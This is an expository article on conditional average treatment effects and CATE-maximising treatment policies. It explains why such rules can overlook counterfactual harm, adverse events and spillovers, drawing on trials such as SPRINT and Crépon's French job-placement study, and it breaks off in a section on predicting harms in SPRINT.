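# Maximising the Conditional Average Treatment Effect, and the Side Effects It Leaves Out

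## Treatment effects, treatment rules and three kinds of side effect

Causal machine learning estimates the effects of an action, such as how much a drug lowers a patient's risk or how much a discount raises the chance that a customer buys. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) uses diabetes to explain how this differs from ordinary prediction. An ordinary model identifies patients at high risk of developing the disease, while a causal model estimates how much an antidiabetic drug would change a patient's risk, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe it.

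A common way to act on such estimates in medicine, marketing and online recommendation is to give each person the option with the largest estimated benefit for people like them. This rule uses only the average effect on a single outcome, so it can favour a treatment that injures some of the people who get it, or one that damages something left out of the calculation. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it.

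### Potential outcomes and what a trial can show

A treatment is anything that someone could do or not do to a person, such as a pill, a school curriculum or an email. In the usual notation, Y is the outcome of interest, with larger values better. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, whether or not they occur. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

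Nobody can observe an individual treatment effect, because each person gets only one option. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the child would have had after a year of the standard programme. Holland admitted that some cases look easier. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of knowing both outcomes, but only by assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed as it was. They would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering all morning.

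His way round the problem, for people, was to give up on individuals and estimate averages. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over the population. The right-hand side can be estimated without anyone receiving both options, because one group of people can supply the average of Y(1) and another the average of Y(0). A randomised trial assigns people to the groups by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect.

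A trial gives not just the average outcome under each option but the whole distribution, such as the share of patients who live one year or five years with the drug and without it. It never pairs a treated patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient untreated.

An average over everybody can hide large differences between groups, so analysts also take it among people who share the same recorded characteristics x, such as age, diagnosis or purchase history. This is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

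τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Marketing analysts call the conditional average treatment effect, τ(x), "uplift", and many researchers call it the "individual treatment effect". Vegetabile (2021) argues against the second name in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*. In his counterexample, each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where the data record x but not z. If z tends to be low where x is high, the two can cancel on average, so that τ(x) equals 1 for every value of x. The treatment then looks equally good for everyone. Vegetabile says only that the effect could be negative for "many individuals", but the variances in his model imply that it is negative for about 36% of people.

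A person's CATE also depends on which characteristics researchers record. In another of Vegetabile's models, a single randomised trial gives τ = x₁² + 1 when an analyst groups people by x₁ and τ = 3 − x₂² when the analyst groups them by x₂. Someone with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 has a CATE of +1 in the first analysis and −1 in the second. Both figures are correct because they are averages over different groups to which the person belongs.

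### From effects to a rule

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an option to each person from their recorded characteristics. With two options, π(x) = 1 means that people with characteristics x get the treatment, and π(x) = 0 means that they do not. The value of a policy is the average outcome the population would have if everyone got what the policy prescribes. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) has the formula in its usual form:

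V(π) = E[Y(π(X))] = E[π(X)·Y(1) + (1 − π(X))·Y(0)]

The longer expression picks out Y(1) for the people whom the policy treats and Y(0) for the rest.

An invented data set in Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) can illustrate the arithmetic. It has twenty patients, some of whom get a heart transplant. The outcome is high blood pressure, so a lower risk is better. Among the eight patients in non-critical condition, a transplant doubles the risk from 25% to 50%. Among the twelve in critical condition, it halves the risk from 67% to 33%. We can use these figures to calculate the value of any policy. If nobody gets a transplant, 50% of the population have high blood pressure. This falls to 40% if everybody gets one and 30% if only the critical patients do.

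The last of these, the CATE-maximising rule, is to treat only people whose estimated effect is beneficial or, if treatment is costly, whose estimated benefit exceeds the cost. With more than two options, the rule is to give each person the option with the best average outcome for people with their characteristics. If the estimates are right, no other policy based on the same characteristics has a higher value, because V(π) is an average over the values of x and the rule gives the best available term at each value.

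Such a policy can be found indirectly or directly. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) mostly uses the indirect method, estimating τ(x) and then applying a decision rule that can make no recommendation where the estimate is too uncertain. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) also describes the direct method, which searches for the policy with the highest estimated value without first estimating treatment effects. The choice of method affects statistical accuracy, but the target is the average of Y either way.

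### Four types of person

Suppose the outcome has two possible values, such as survival or death. Then there are only four combinations of Y(0) and Y(1). Some people are fine either way, because they live with or without the treatment. Some are helped, because they live only if treated. Some are harmed, because they live only if untreated. The rest are badly off either way, because they die with or without the treatment. Names for these groups vary. *On the Probability of Immunity* (2023), for example, calls them immune, benefited, harmed and doomed.

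The survival rate with treatment is the share who are fine either way plus the share helped. The survival rate without treatment is the share who are fine either way plus the share harmed. Subtracting one from the other, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) does, leaves

average effect = share helped − share harmed

and the same holds for the CATE within any group. A trial supplies the two survival rates, and the four shares must add up to 100%. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the trial leaves one share free.

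*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an A/B test, an experiment that online platforms routinely run to compare two versions of a product. Suppose half of the users click under each version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. The test results would be the same in both cases, and in any case between them. Kallus calls the share of people who end up worse off the fraction negatively affected. A plainer name is the harm rate. It is always measured against a default action, usually no treatment, standard care or the existing version. Kallus proves that, outside special cases, even unlimited data do not determine the harm rate.

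Sorting individual patients is no easier. A treated patient who survives may be fine either way or helped, and an untreated patient who survives may be fine either way or harmed. The analysis in *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) can label some patients, but only if it assumes that the harmed group is empty. Every untreated survivor must then be fine either way, and every treated patient who dies must be badly off either way. Because the analysis assumes that the treatment harms nobody, it cannot be used to test whether it does.

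In favour of the CATE-maximising rule, Kallus notes that with a yes/no outcome, the policy with the highest value also gives the smallest share of people the option that is worse for them. But this share counts a patient who dies for lack of a drug the same as one whom the drug kills, while a harm rate measured against no treatment counts only deaths caused by the drug.

The types themselves are also open to doubt, because they assume that each person already has a fixed outcome under each option. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that this assumption fits some treatments but not others. If a snakebite antidote fails in people with a certain genetic condition, those people are a real group even if nobody has tested them. In Russian roulette, the spin of the cylinder determines who dies, so there is no group of players who are bound to die beforehand.

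### Two treatments with the same effect

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a small example to show what the CATE leaves out. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%.

Richens and colleagues derive the four types from these figures by giving each patient three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant. Patients on treatment 2 survive unless they are allergic, whether or not they are robust. Treatment 1, for example, helps patients who are neither robust nor resistant, who make up 50% × 60% = 30% of the total. Treatment 2 harms those who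 are both robust and allergic, who make up 50% × 20% = 10%.

| Type of patient | If untreated | If treated | Share under treatment 1 | Share under treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | lives | lives | 50% | 40% |
| Helped | dies | lives | 30% | 40% |
| Harmed | lives | dies | 0% | 10% |
| Badly off either way | dies | dies | 20% | 10% |
| *Survival with treatment* | | | 80% | 80% |
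| *Survival without treatment* | | | 50% | 50% |
| *CATE (helped minus harmed)* | | | 30 points | 30 points |

The CATE-maximising rule ranks the two treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues claim that doctors "systematically favour treatment 1" because it never kills anyone who would have lived. They cite no survey for this, so it is best read as an appeal to intuition, though many readers will share it. Of every hundred patients, treatment 2 rescues ten more than treatment 1 but kills ten who would have recovered without treatment. Anyone who prefers treatment 1 is therefore giving the ten deaths more weight than the ten extra rescues. Richens and colleagues go on to base a formal measure of harm on this comparison.

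Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but its harm rate is 10% because half of those patients were not robust and would have died of the disease anyway. This figure assumes that allergy and robustness are unrelated. If all the allergic patients were non-robust, treatment 2 would leave nobody worse off than no treatment. If they were all robust, it would harm 20%. In all these cases, survival in a trial would be 50% without the drug and 80% with it, the same as in a trial of treatment 1. The zero in the table therefore has to come from the description of treatment 1, since it can't be derived from outcome statistics.

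Suppose that a blood test could detect the allergy, so that it became one of the recorded characteristics. The CATE of treatment 2 would then be +50 points for non-allergic patients and −50 points for allergic ones. The CATE-maximising rule would give treatment 2 to the non-allergic patients, all of whom would live, and treatment 1 to the allergic patients, 80% of whom would live. Overall survival would rise to 96%, and the rule would harm nobody. If the rule goes wrong in the original example, it does so because of differences between patients that nobody has recorded.

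### Three things called side effects

In everyday speech, a side effect is any unwanted result of a treatment. The CATE-maximising rule can miss unwanted results for three reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

An *adverse event* is a bad result on some outcome other than the one being maximised. For example, a blood thinner prevents strokes but causes bleeding. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) uses Y for the primary outcome and a separate variable ξ (xi) for the adverse event, with potential outcomes ξ(0) and ξ(1). Choosing a policy to maximise the average of Y takes no account of ξ, however large the treatment's effect on it. But a trial that records bleeding can estimate its rate in the same way as the rate of strokes. A patient who has an adverse event may still be better off on balance, for instance if the drug causes a little bleeding but prevents a stroke.

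*Counterfactual harm* occurs when a person ends up worse off than they would have been under the default action, and it can occur on the same outcome that the policy maximises. Suppose a shop redesigns its app to keep customers, and the new layout retains some who would have left but drives away others who would have stayed. Retention may rise overall, because the average already includes the lost customers and the gains outweigh them. The two-treatment example shows only this kind of side effect. The allergic reaction in that example is not an adverse event, as a rash would be, because it matters only through survival, which is the outcome being maximised.

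A *spillover* is an effect of treating one person on somebody else. For example, coaching may help a job-seeker win a post that would otherwise have gone to another applicant. Writing Y(0) for an applicant's outcome without coaching assumes that this outcome is the same whoever else is coached. Feuerriegel and colleagues list among the standard assumptions for estimating treatment effects that treating one patient does not affect the outcomes of others. When this assumption fails, even a well-run trial can mislead. If ten coached applicants take ten jobs that members of the control group would have got, the coached group looks better and the control group looks worse, so the trial shows a benefit although no more people are in work than before.

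## The case for maximising the expected outcome, and what it assumes

Economists argue for the CATE-maximising rule by imagining a planner who must choose treatments for a large and varied population. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, gives the examples of a physician who has seen patients' histories and test results, and a judge who has seen offenders' criminal records and their demeanour in court. Neither can know how a particular person will respond or distinguish between people with the same observed characteristics, so they can only choose a rule that assigns treatments based on those characteristics.

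Manski's planner is a utilitarian who wants the population's average welfare to be as high as possible. Welfare could be a patient's health minus the cost of treatment, in comparable units. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, states that if the planner knows how the population responds to each treatment, the best rule maximises average welfare among people with the same observed characteristics. The rule also gives an individual patient the best available chance of survival, if survival is all she cares about and her recorded characteristics are all that anyone knows about her.

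### Why the best rule treats when τ(x) is positive

Start with a policy that treats nobody. Its value is E[Y(0)]. Treating a person changes their outcome by Y(1) − Y(0), so the value of any other policy π is

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)·(Y(1) − Y(0))]

The policy gives everyone with characteristics x the same option. We can therefore average the individual effects within each such group first, which turns them into the CATE:

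V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)·τ(X)]

The planner cannot change the first term. In the second term, each group the policy treats adds its τ(x), weighted by the group's size, and untreated groups add nothing. The total is largest when the policy treats every group with a positive τ(x) and no group with a negative one.

The transplant data from Hernán and Robins's textbook illustrate this sum. Without transplants, 50% of the patients avoid high blood pressure. Critical patients are 60% of the population and gain 33 percentage points on average, so treating them adds 20 points to the total. Non-critical patients are 40% and lose 25 points on average, so treating them as well subtracts 10. The calculation does not use individual treatment effects.

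Manski also uses the argument to measure the value of information. Recording more characteristics cannot lower the best achievable welfare, because the planner can always ignore them. In the transplant data, a doctor who could not tell critical patients from the rest would do best to treat everyone, and 60% would avoid high blood pressure. Knowing who is critical raises this to 70%, so the most the doctor should give up for that knowledge is 10 percentage points.

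Manski is scathing about the usual alternative of keeping the old treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant benefit from the new one. The US Food and Drug Administration normally asks for this in two independent trials. A significance test guards first against adopting a useless treatment and only then against missing a useful one, and it takes no account of how much damage either mistake would do. He prefers to compare rules by their regret, the gap between the welfare a rule achieves and the welfare of the best possible rule. He favours rules that keep the largest possible regret small, though he doesn't claim that every planner must choose this way. Utilitarians give the old treatment no special status. This explains much of the disagreement over harm, because harm is measured from a default.

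### Two routes to the rule

Analysts who take the indirect route and estimate τ(x) first can use several methods. Causal forests average many decision trees, each of which divides people into groups with different treatment effects. The X-learner uses the untreated people to predict what each treated person's outcome would have been without treatment, and vice versa, then models the differences between observed and predicted outcomes. The R-learner subtracts the values that x predicts from each person's outcome and treatment, then models how the remaining variation in outcome depends on the remaining variation in treatment.

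Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, use a fourth method, the doubly robust or DR-learner. It begins by predicting each person's outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x), and their probability of getting the treatment, e(x). It then gives each person a score, Γ:

- if treated, Γ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (Y − μ₁(x)) / e(x)
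- if untreated, Γ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) − (Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))

Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and the predicted recovery rates are 60% with it and 50% without. A treated patient who recovers scores 0.1 + 0.4/0.5 = 0.9. An untreated patient who recovers scores 0.1 − 0.5/0.5 = −0.9. The scores of people with the same x average to τ(x) as long as either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, though neither score is believable as that patient's own effect. The last step is to fit a model that predicts the score from x.

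Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, search directly for the best policy, a method they call empirical welfare maximisation, and apply it to data from a trial of job training, the National JTPA Study. To estimate what a policy would achieve, they use the people who happened to get the option that the policy would have given them, and weight each by how unlikely that was. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, use the doubly robust scores instead. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

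(1/n) Σ (2π(xᵢ) − 1)·Γᵢ

which adds the scores of the people whom the policy would treat and subtracts the scores of the rest.

The analyst has to limit the candidate policies in advance, for instance to short decision trees. Athey and Wager give practical reasons: an ambulance crew can apply a simple tree in the field, and fairness may require a rule that uses only income or test scores. There is also a statistical reason, which *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) takes from Jörg Stoye. If a characteristic such as income varies continuously and any policy is allowed, the worst-case regret does not shrink however much data the planner collects. Hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so without further assumptions the data contain no information about the next person's group.

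Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, when the set of candidate policies is limited, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so four times the data halves the bound. No method can guarantee a faster rate in general. Their proof requires known treatment probabilities, as in a trial. Athey and Wager reach the same rate when analysts have to estimate those probabilities from observational data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) identifies this as the key departure from the earlier work. The approach is attractive because the search can find a nearly optimal policy even when the data are too thin to estimate τ(x) accurately. As Liu and Ghassami (2026) point out in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, a decision depends only on whether τ(x) is positive. Estimating +30 points where the truth is +5 therefore doesn't change the decision,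 but estimating −1 where the truth is +1 does.

These guarantees compare the chosen policy only with the best candidate policy, which may itself be poor. If the only candidates were to give transplants to everyone or to nobody, the search would correctly choose to give them to everyone, even though the operation doubles non-critical patients' risk.

### The fewest people on the wrong option

Similar algebra proves the point that Kallus makes in the rule's favour, that with a yes/no outcome it puts the fewest people on the worse of their two options. Take a group of people with the same x, of whom treatment helps a share h and harms a share g, so that τ(x) = h − g. If the policy treats the group, the harmed people get the worse of their two options. If it doesn't, the helped people do. It makes no difference to anyone else. The share of the whole population on the wrong option is therefore

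M(π) = E[π(X)·g(X) + (1 − π(X))·h(X)] = E[h(X)] − E[π(X)·τ(X)]

The last term also appears in V(π), but with a plus sign. Every point that a policy adds to the average outcome therefore takes a point off the share of people on the wrong option, M(π), which Kallus calls the misclassification rate. The policy that maximises the average outcome also minimises this rate. This is surprising because nobody can measure M(π), since trials do not reveal h and g separately. We can find the policy that makes it as small as possible without knowing how small that is. Kallus adds that the data never rule out a value of zero for the best policy, but rarely establish it either.

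The result depends on the outcome being yes/no, so that every gain and every loss is the same size. Suppose instead that a treatment adds one year of life for 90% of a group and shortens life by 20 years for the other 10%. The average effect is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 years, so the CATE-maximising rule withholds the treatment, even though 90% of the group would be better off with it. Few people would object, but the rule no longer minimises the number of people who get the wrong option.

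Even with a yes/no outcome, getting the option that is worse for you is different from ending up worse off than before. Suppose treatment would make 60% of a group better off and 40% worse off by the same amount, and nothing on record distinguishes them. A planner could treat everyone, no one, or a random half.

| Share of the group treated | On the worse of their two options | Worse off than with no treatment | Average effect |
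|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| Half, at random | 50% | 20% | +10 points |
| All | 40% | 40% | +20 points |

The CATE-maximising rule treats everyone, which gives the smallest figure in the second column and the largest in the third. Someone who wanted to leave as few people as possible worse off than they are now would treat nobody. The third column also depends on whether the group is already being treated. If everyone were already on the treatment, keeping it would make nobody worse off than they are now, and withdrawing it would make 60% worse off.

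A utilitarian can answer the third column by arguing that the 60% who go without help matter as much as the 40% who are injured, and that a rule protecting the 40% at the expense of the 60% leaves more people badly off. This argument works only if a planner may trade one person's loss for another's gain, which the derivation assumes.

### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation is sound, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions. Some of the assumptions are about what is worth maximising, and if they are wrong, even a perfect estimate of τ(x) leads to the wrong choice. Others are about whether τ(x) can be estimated from the data at all.

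**The argument assumes that one number, Y, captures everything that matters.** Athey and Wager interpret Y as a utility, such as a person's benefit minus the cost of treatment. In practice Y is often whatever outcome the data set contains, and the rule then leaves out adverse events such as bleeding. One remedy is to put a separate limit on those events. Y can also leave out long-term effects. Manski notes that planners often care about long-term outcomes when studies have measured only short-term ones.

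**Equal gains and losses to different people cancel out.** This is why a 60/40 split counts as +20 points. Some critics would give losses more weight than gains, and others worry about who bears the losses. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2023) simulates a population with two equally large social groups, in which treatment helps people who score high on some characteristic and one group tends to score lower. In a sample of 100 people, the CATE-maximising rule treated fewer than 7% of the lower-scoring group. That sample was extreme, but the paper's formulas still imply that in a large population the rule would treat about 16% of the lower-scoring group and 84% of the other. The rule is right about the effects but doesn't take the gap between the groups into account. Manski does not insist that a utilitarian view suits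 every setting. He points out that under other views, how much a person's welfare counts usually depends on how everyone else is doing, so the planner can no longer decide for each group separately.

**The argument assumes that treating one person affects nobody else.** Manski calls such treatment individualistic and analyses only that case. An experiment that Crépon and colleagues published in 2013 shows why the assumption matters. They studied a job-placement programme for young, educated job-seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. For each market, they randomly chose whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job-seekers would be assigned to the programme, and then randomly chose the individuals. They could therefore compare people left out of the programme in markets where many others got help with people in markets where nobody did.

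After eight months, job-seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of eligible job-seekers left out of the programme, especially in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in one city would have found a positive effect, and maximising the CATE would have meant extending the programme to everyone.

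**Treatment is as good as random, given x.** A randomised trial makes this true by design, but it can fail in hospital records because doctors choose each patient's treatment. Liu and Ghassami study what happens when the record contains only a rough version of the information the doctor used, such as a triage category instead of the true severity of a disease. Suppose half the patients in the "moderate" category are severe cases, of whom 40% recover untreated, and half are mild cases, of whom 80% do. A drug raises both rates by 10 points. If doctors give it to three-quarters of the severe cases and one-quarter of the mild ones, 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients. The estimated effect is −10 points, so the rule withholds a drug that would have helped.

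**Both options occur at every x.** If surgeons never operate on patients over 85, any estimate of τ(x) for those patients is an extrapolation from younger people. Rarely given treatments are also a problem, because the doubly robust score divides by the probability of treatment. If only 1% of a group get the treatment, each treated person's prediction error is multiplied by 100. When Sharma and Wilder analysed an anti-poverty trial, their model estimated treatment probabilities so close to zero or one for some households that the scores became implausibly large, and they had to replace the estimates with the overall proportion treated.

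The case for maximising the expected outcome assumes that the people treated later resemble the people in the data. Manski assumes that the two populations are identical in distribution, but admits that this is often optimistic and complains that researchers tend to study whoever is easy to study. Even if the populations match, people may behave differently. Athey and Wager observe that patients may be more likely to take a drug their doctor has prescribed than one a trial has assigned to them at random, in which case the effect of offering the drug in the trial is a poor guide to the effect of offering it in the clinic.

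### Targeting by effect and by risk in five trials

All this assumes that analysts can estimate τ(x) well enough to act on it. Many public programmes don't try to, and instead offer their limited places to the people predicted to fare worst without help, as when a school tutors the pupils most likely to fail. This risk-based targeting doesn't require a trial, only records of how people fared before the programme existed. It makes sense to a utilitarian if the people at greatest risk also gain the most.

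Sharma and Wilder used five randomised trials to find out which approach does more good.

| Trial | People or households analysed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capital grants to very poor families in India | 796 | household spending |
| National Supported Work job training, United States | 722 | income in 1978 |
| Liquorice gargle before surgery | 236 | throat pain after four hours |
| Acupuncture for chronic headache | 401 | headache severity after a year |
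| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee (STAR) | 3,712 | test scores |

They first checked whether people at higher risk benefit more. Higher-risk people did on average in most of the trials, but not in the job-training trial, and the estimates in every trial were too imprecise to establish much. They then used the DR-learner to estimate each person's τ(x) from recorded characteristics, and compared the average benefit among the people each approach would select.

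Targeting by effect was significantly better than targeting by risk in only one trial, the Tennessee class-size experiment, which was by far the largest. It looked better in the job-training trial, but the difference was within the margin of error. There was no clear difference in the other three. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing people at random, but the difference was within the margin of error in every trial.

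Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better model by ranking people on their doubly robust scores, which incorporate the outcome that each person went on to have. Targeting by effect then did clearly better in all five trials. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data, and when they gave people at high risk twice the weight of people at low risk. They conclude that the main obstacle to targeting by effect is poor data, not bias or a concern for the worst off. But, as they acknowledge, no real programme can rank people by outcomes that have not happened yet. The comparison also favours targeting by effect, because it uses the same kind of score to rank people and to measure how much they gained. A treated patient who happened to recover gets a high score, like the 0.9 in the coin-toss example, and that score then counts as a large benefit of selecting them. The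 result is better read as an upper limit on what targeting by effect could achieve than as a forecast.

This is a modest record for the CATE-maximising rule. The mathematical case assumes that the planner knows τ(x), but with data on a few hundred people and the characteristics that trials usually record, planners may know too little about it to beat a simple risk score. The five trials provide no evidence for or against harm, because Sharma and Wilder compared average benefits and did not try to count people who ended up worse off.

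### Rules that abstain

An obvious response to poor estimates is to act only on the good ones. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) tests such a rule. Many machine-learning methods compress a patient's characteristics into a few numbers before estimating τ(x), and may lose information about why some patients got the treatment and others did not. Melnychuk and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on the effect that allow for this loss. Their rule is to treat if both bounds are above zero, not to treat if both are below zero, and otherwise to defer the decision, for instance to a doctor.

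Letting a model defer usually improves the decisions it still makes. On one simulated data set, a standard neural network chose wrongly for 31% of people when it had to decide for everyone. When it could defer, it was wrong in about 18% of the cases it decided.

A decision is "wrong" here if it disagrees with the sign of the true τ(x), so a treatment that injures many patients counts as correct if it helps slightly more of them. The rule therefore doesn't safeguard patients against harm. In the 60/40 group, τ(x) is +20 points. With little data the range might run from −10 to +50, and the rule would defer. As the data improve, the range narrows around +20 and the rule treats everyone, which is correct by its own standard, even though 40% of them end up worse off. Conversely, the rule would defer on a drug that helps 2% of patients and harms nobody if the trial were too small to distinguish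 the drug's effect from zero.

Deferring can reduce harm by accident. If the doctor uses standard care whenever the rule defers, fewer people get the new treatment and so fewer are injured by it. But the rule defers because the average effect is hard to estimate, not because the treatment is dangerous. More data will make it defer less often without making the treatment any safer.

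## Why personalised medicine usually estimates benefit alone

Richens, Beard and Thompson, who devised the two-treatment example, claim that existing approaches reduce the choice of treatment to a comparison of treatment effects. This is largely true of the models that medical researchers publish, but less true of how doctors use them. The claim combines two criticisms, that the models leave out adverse events, such as bleeding, and that they cannot show whether a treatment worsens, for some patients, the same outcome it improves on average.

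### What the published models estimate

The usual set-up includes only one outcome. Feuerriegel and colleagues say an analyst needs a treatment, an observed outcome and the patient's characteristics. In their cancer example, these are a type of chemotherapy, the size of the tumour and the patient's medical history. A policy that maximised tumour shrinkage would choose the harshest chemotherapy whenever it shrank tumours slightly more, however ill it made people. Feuerriegel and colleagues also discuss side effects, and suggest that causal machine learning could find the patients whose metabolism makes a drug dangerous. But this would require another model, with the side effect as its outcome.

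Sadique, Grieve and colleagues (2022) begin *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* by observing that personalised medicine needs reliable evidence on how effectiveness, harms and costs differ between patients. They then apply a causal forest to a trial with 2,463 critically ill patients aged 65 or over, in which doctors tolerated lower blood pressure to give less of the drugs that raise it. They estimate the effect on deaths within 90 days. Death from any cause is a better target than tumour size because it includes deaths caused by the treatment, but it still leaves out non-fatal harms and gives only the balance of lives saved and lost.

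*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 randomised trials to predict which patients benefit most. All of them cited the PATH Statement, expert recommendations from 2020 for making such predictions. Some reports used risk models to predict each patient's chance of the bad outcome, then compared the treatment's effect in low-risk and high-risk patients. Others used effect models, which estimate τ(x) directly from many characteristics, often with machine learning. Seven reports used both.

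| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Analysts claimed that the effect varies between patients | 23 | 31 |
| Reviewers found the claim credible | 20 | 10 |

The reviewers' criteria favour risk models, which test a single characteristic (the risk score) that already has strong support. Two of the four reviewers were also closely involved in producing the PATH Statement, which recommends risk modelling when a trial shows an overall effect. But there were good reasons to distrust many of the effect models. Half of them tested 17 or more characteristics that might alter the effect, usually with little prior evidence for any of them, and only ten reports checked their predictions on patients outside the original data.

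Selby and colleagues give no count of the reports that modelled harms or weighed them against benefits. *Machine Learning Methods to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects* (Zhang, Kreif and colleagues, 2024) doesn't give one either, because it classifies methods by the statistical problems each can handle. Selby and colleagues considered adverse effects only at the last stage of their review, when they asked whether a credible finding was clinically important, meaning that it could justify different treatments for different patients. They checked whether all the outcomes studied, including adverse effects, favoured the same treatment, and rejected two risk models because the outcomes conflicted.

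They list the findings that passed, with the outcomes used for each. Only one entry includes a harm of treatment among its outcomes. It comes from a comparison of blood thinners that counted strokes, major bleeding and deaths together. At least six others mention adverse effects or complications in describing who gains. But the list doesn't reliably show how many analysts considered harm. One of those six comes from a study of blood-pressure treatment that modelled adverse events separately, yet its listed outcomes are only cardiovascular disease and death.

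Richens and colleagues are therefore roughly right about what the models estimate, although some analysts consider harms when interpreting the results. Adding a model of bleeding would address only the first complaint, because that model would also estimate an average effect.

### The high-benefit approach to blood pressure

Doctors usually give preventive treatment to people at high risk of disease. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) instead proposes treating everyone whose estimated benefit is above zero. This "high-benefit approach" is the CATE-maximising rule.

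Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa tested it on two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, which aims for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 120 mmHg instead of below 140. The larger trial, SPRINT, enrolled people without diabetes and found that intensive treatment cut cardiovascular disease by 25%. The other, ACCORD-BP, enrolled people with diabetes and found no clear benefit. The researchers combined data on 10,672 participants and used a causal forest to estimate how much intensive treatment would lower each person's three-year risk of a cardiovascular event. They counted heart attacks and other acute coronary syndromes, strokes, acute heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular disease equally.

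Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered the risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points among those treated. Treating everyone with an estimated benefit above zero lowered it by 9.36 points. The second rule avoided one event for every 11 people treated, compared with one for every 61 under the first. Reweighting the trial data to resemble high-risk adults in the United States gave similar results. In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) describes the gain as fivefold and expects the method to play an important role in precision medicine.

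This is a far bigger advantage than Sharma and Wilder found for targeting by effect in most of their five trials, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa estimate that 78.9% of people with a pressure of at least 130 benefit. If those people gain 9.36 points each, like the high-benefit group as a whole, the other 21.1% must lose about 27 points each for the average across everyone at or above 130 to be as low as 1.65. Intensive treatment would have to cause cardiovascular events in more than a quarter of that 21.1% within three years, yet Physician's Weekly reports only 600 events among more than 8,000 SPRINT participants, or about 7%.

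The calculation is rough, because people above 130 may gain less than people below it. But it is much more likely that the forest's estimates reflected chance rather than real differences between patients than that harm on this scale went unnoticed. Selby and colleagues found two reports that had applied causal forests to SPRINT and ACCORD data, and only one found that the effect varied between patients.

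Even if the estimates were perfect, they would leave out known harms. *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management* notes that intensive treatment led to more renal insufficiency and acute kidney injury in these trials, and that such events may also lead people to stop treatment. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa compare the two approaches on the number of people treated, the average effect, the number treated per event avoided and the total events avoided, none of which accounts for kidney damage.

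Inoue's later review cites side effects against the high-risk approach, since people who don't respond to a treatment may still suffer from it. But this argument also applies to his own rule. Someone whose estimated risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point qualifies for intensive treatment, and so takes on the added risk of kidney injury for almost no benefit.

### The same trial with harms included

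Bress, Greene and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Selection for Intensive Blood Pressure Management*, used SPRINT data to predict both the events that treatment aims to prevent and those it can cause. The data included 600 cardiovascular events, 363 deaths and 481 treatment-related adverse events over a median follow-up of a little more than three years. They predicted every participant's risk of each outcome. The usual measure of such predictions is the C index, which is roughly the probability that, of two people, the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the event sooner. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model for adverse events scored 0.69, almost as good as the 0.71 for cardiovascular events.

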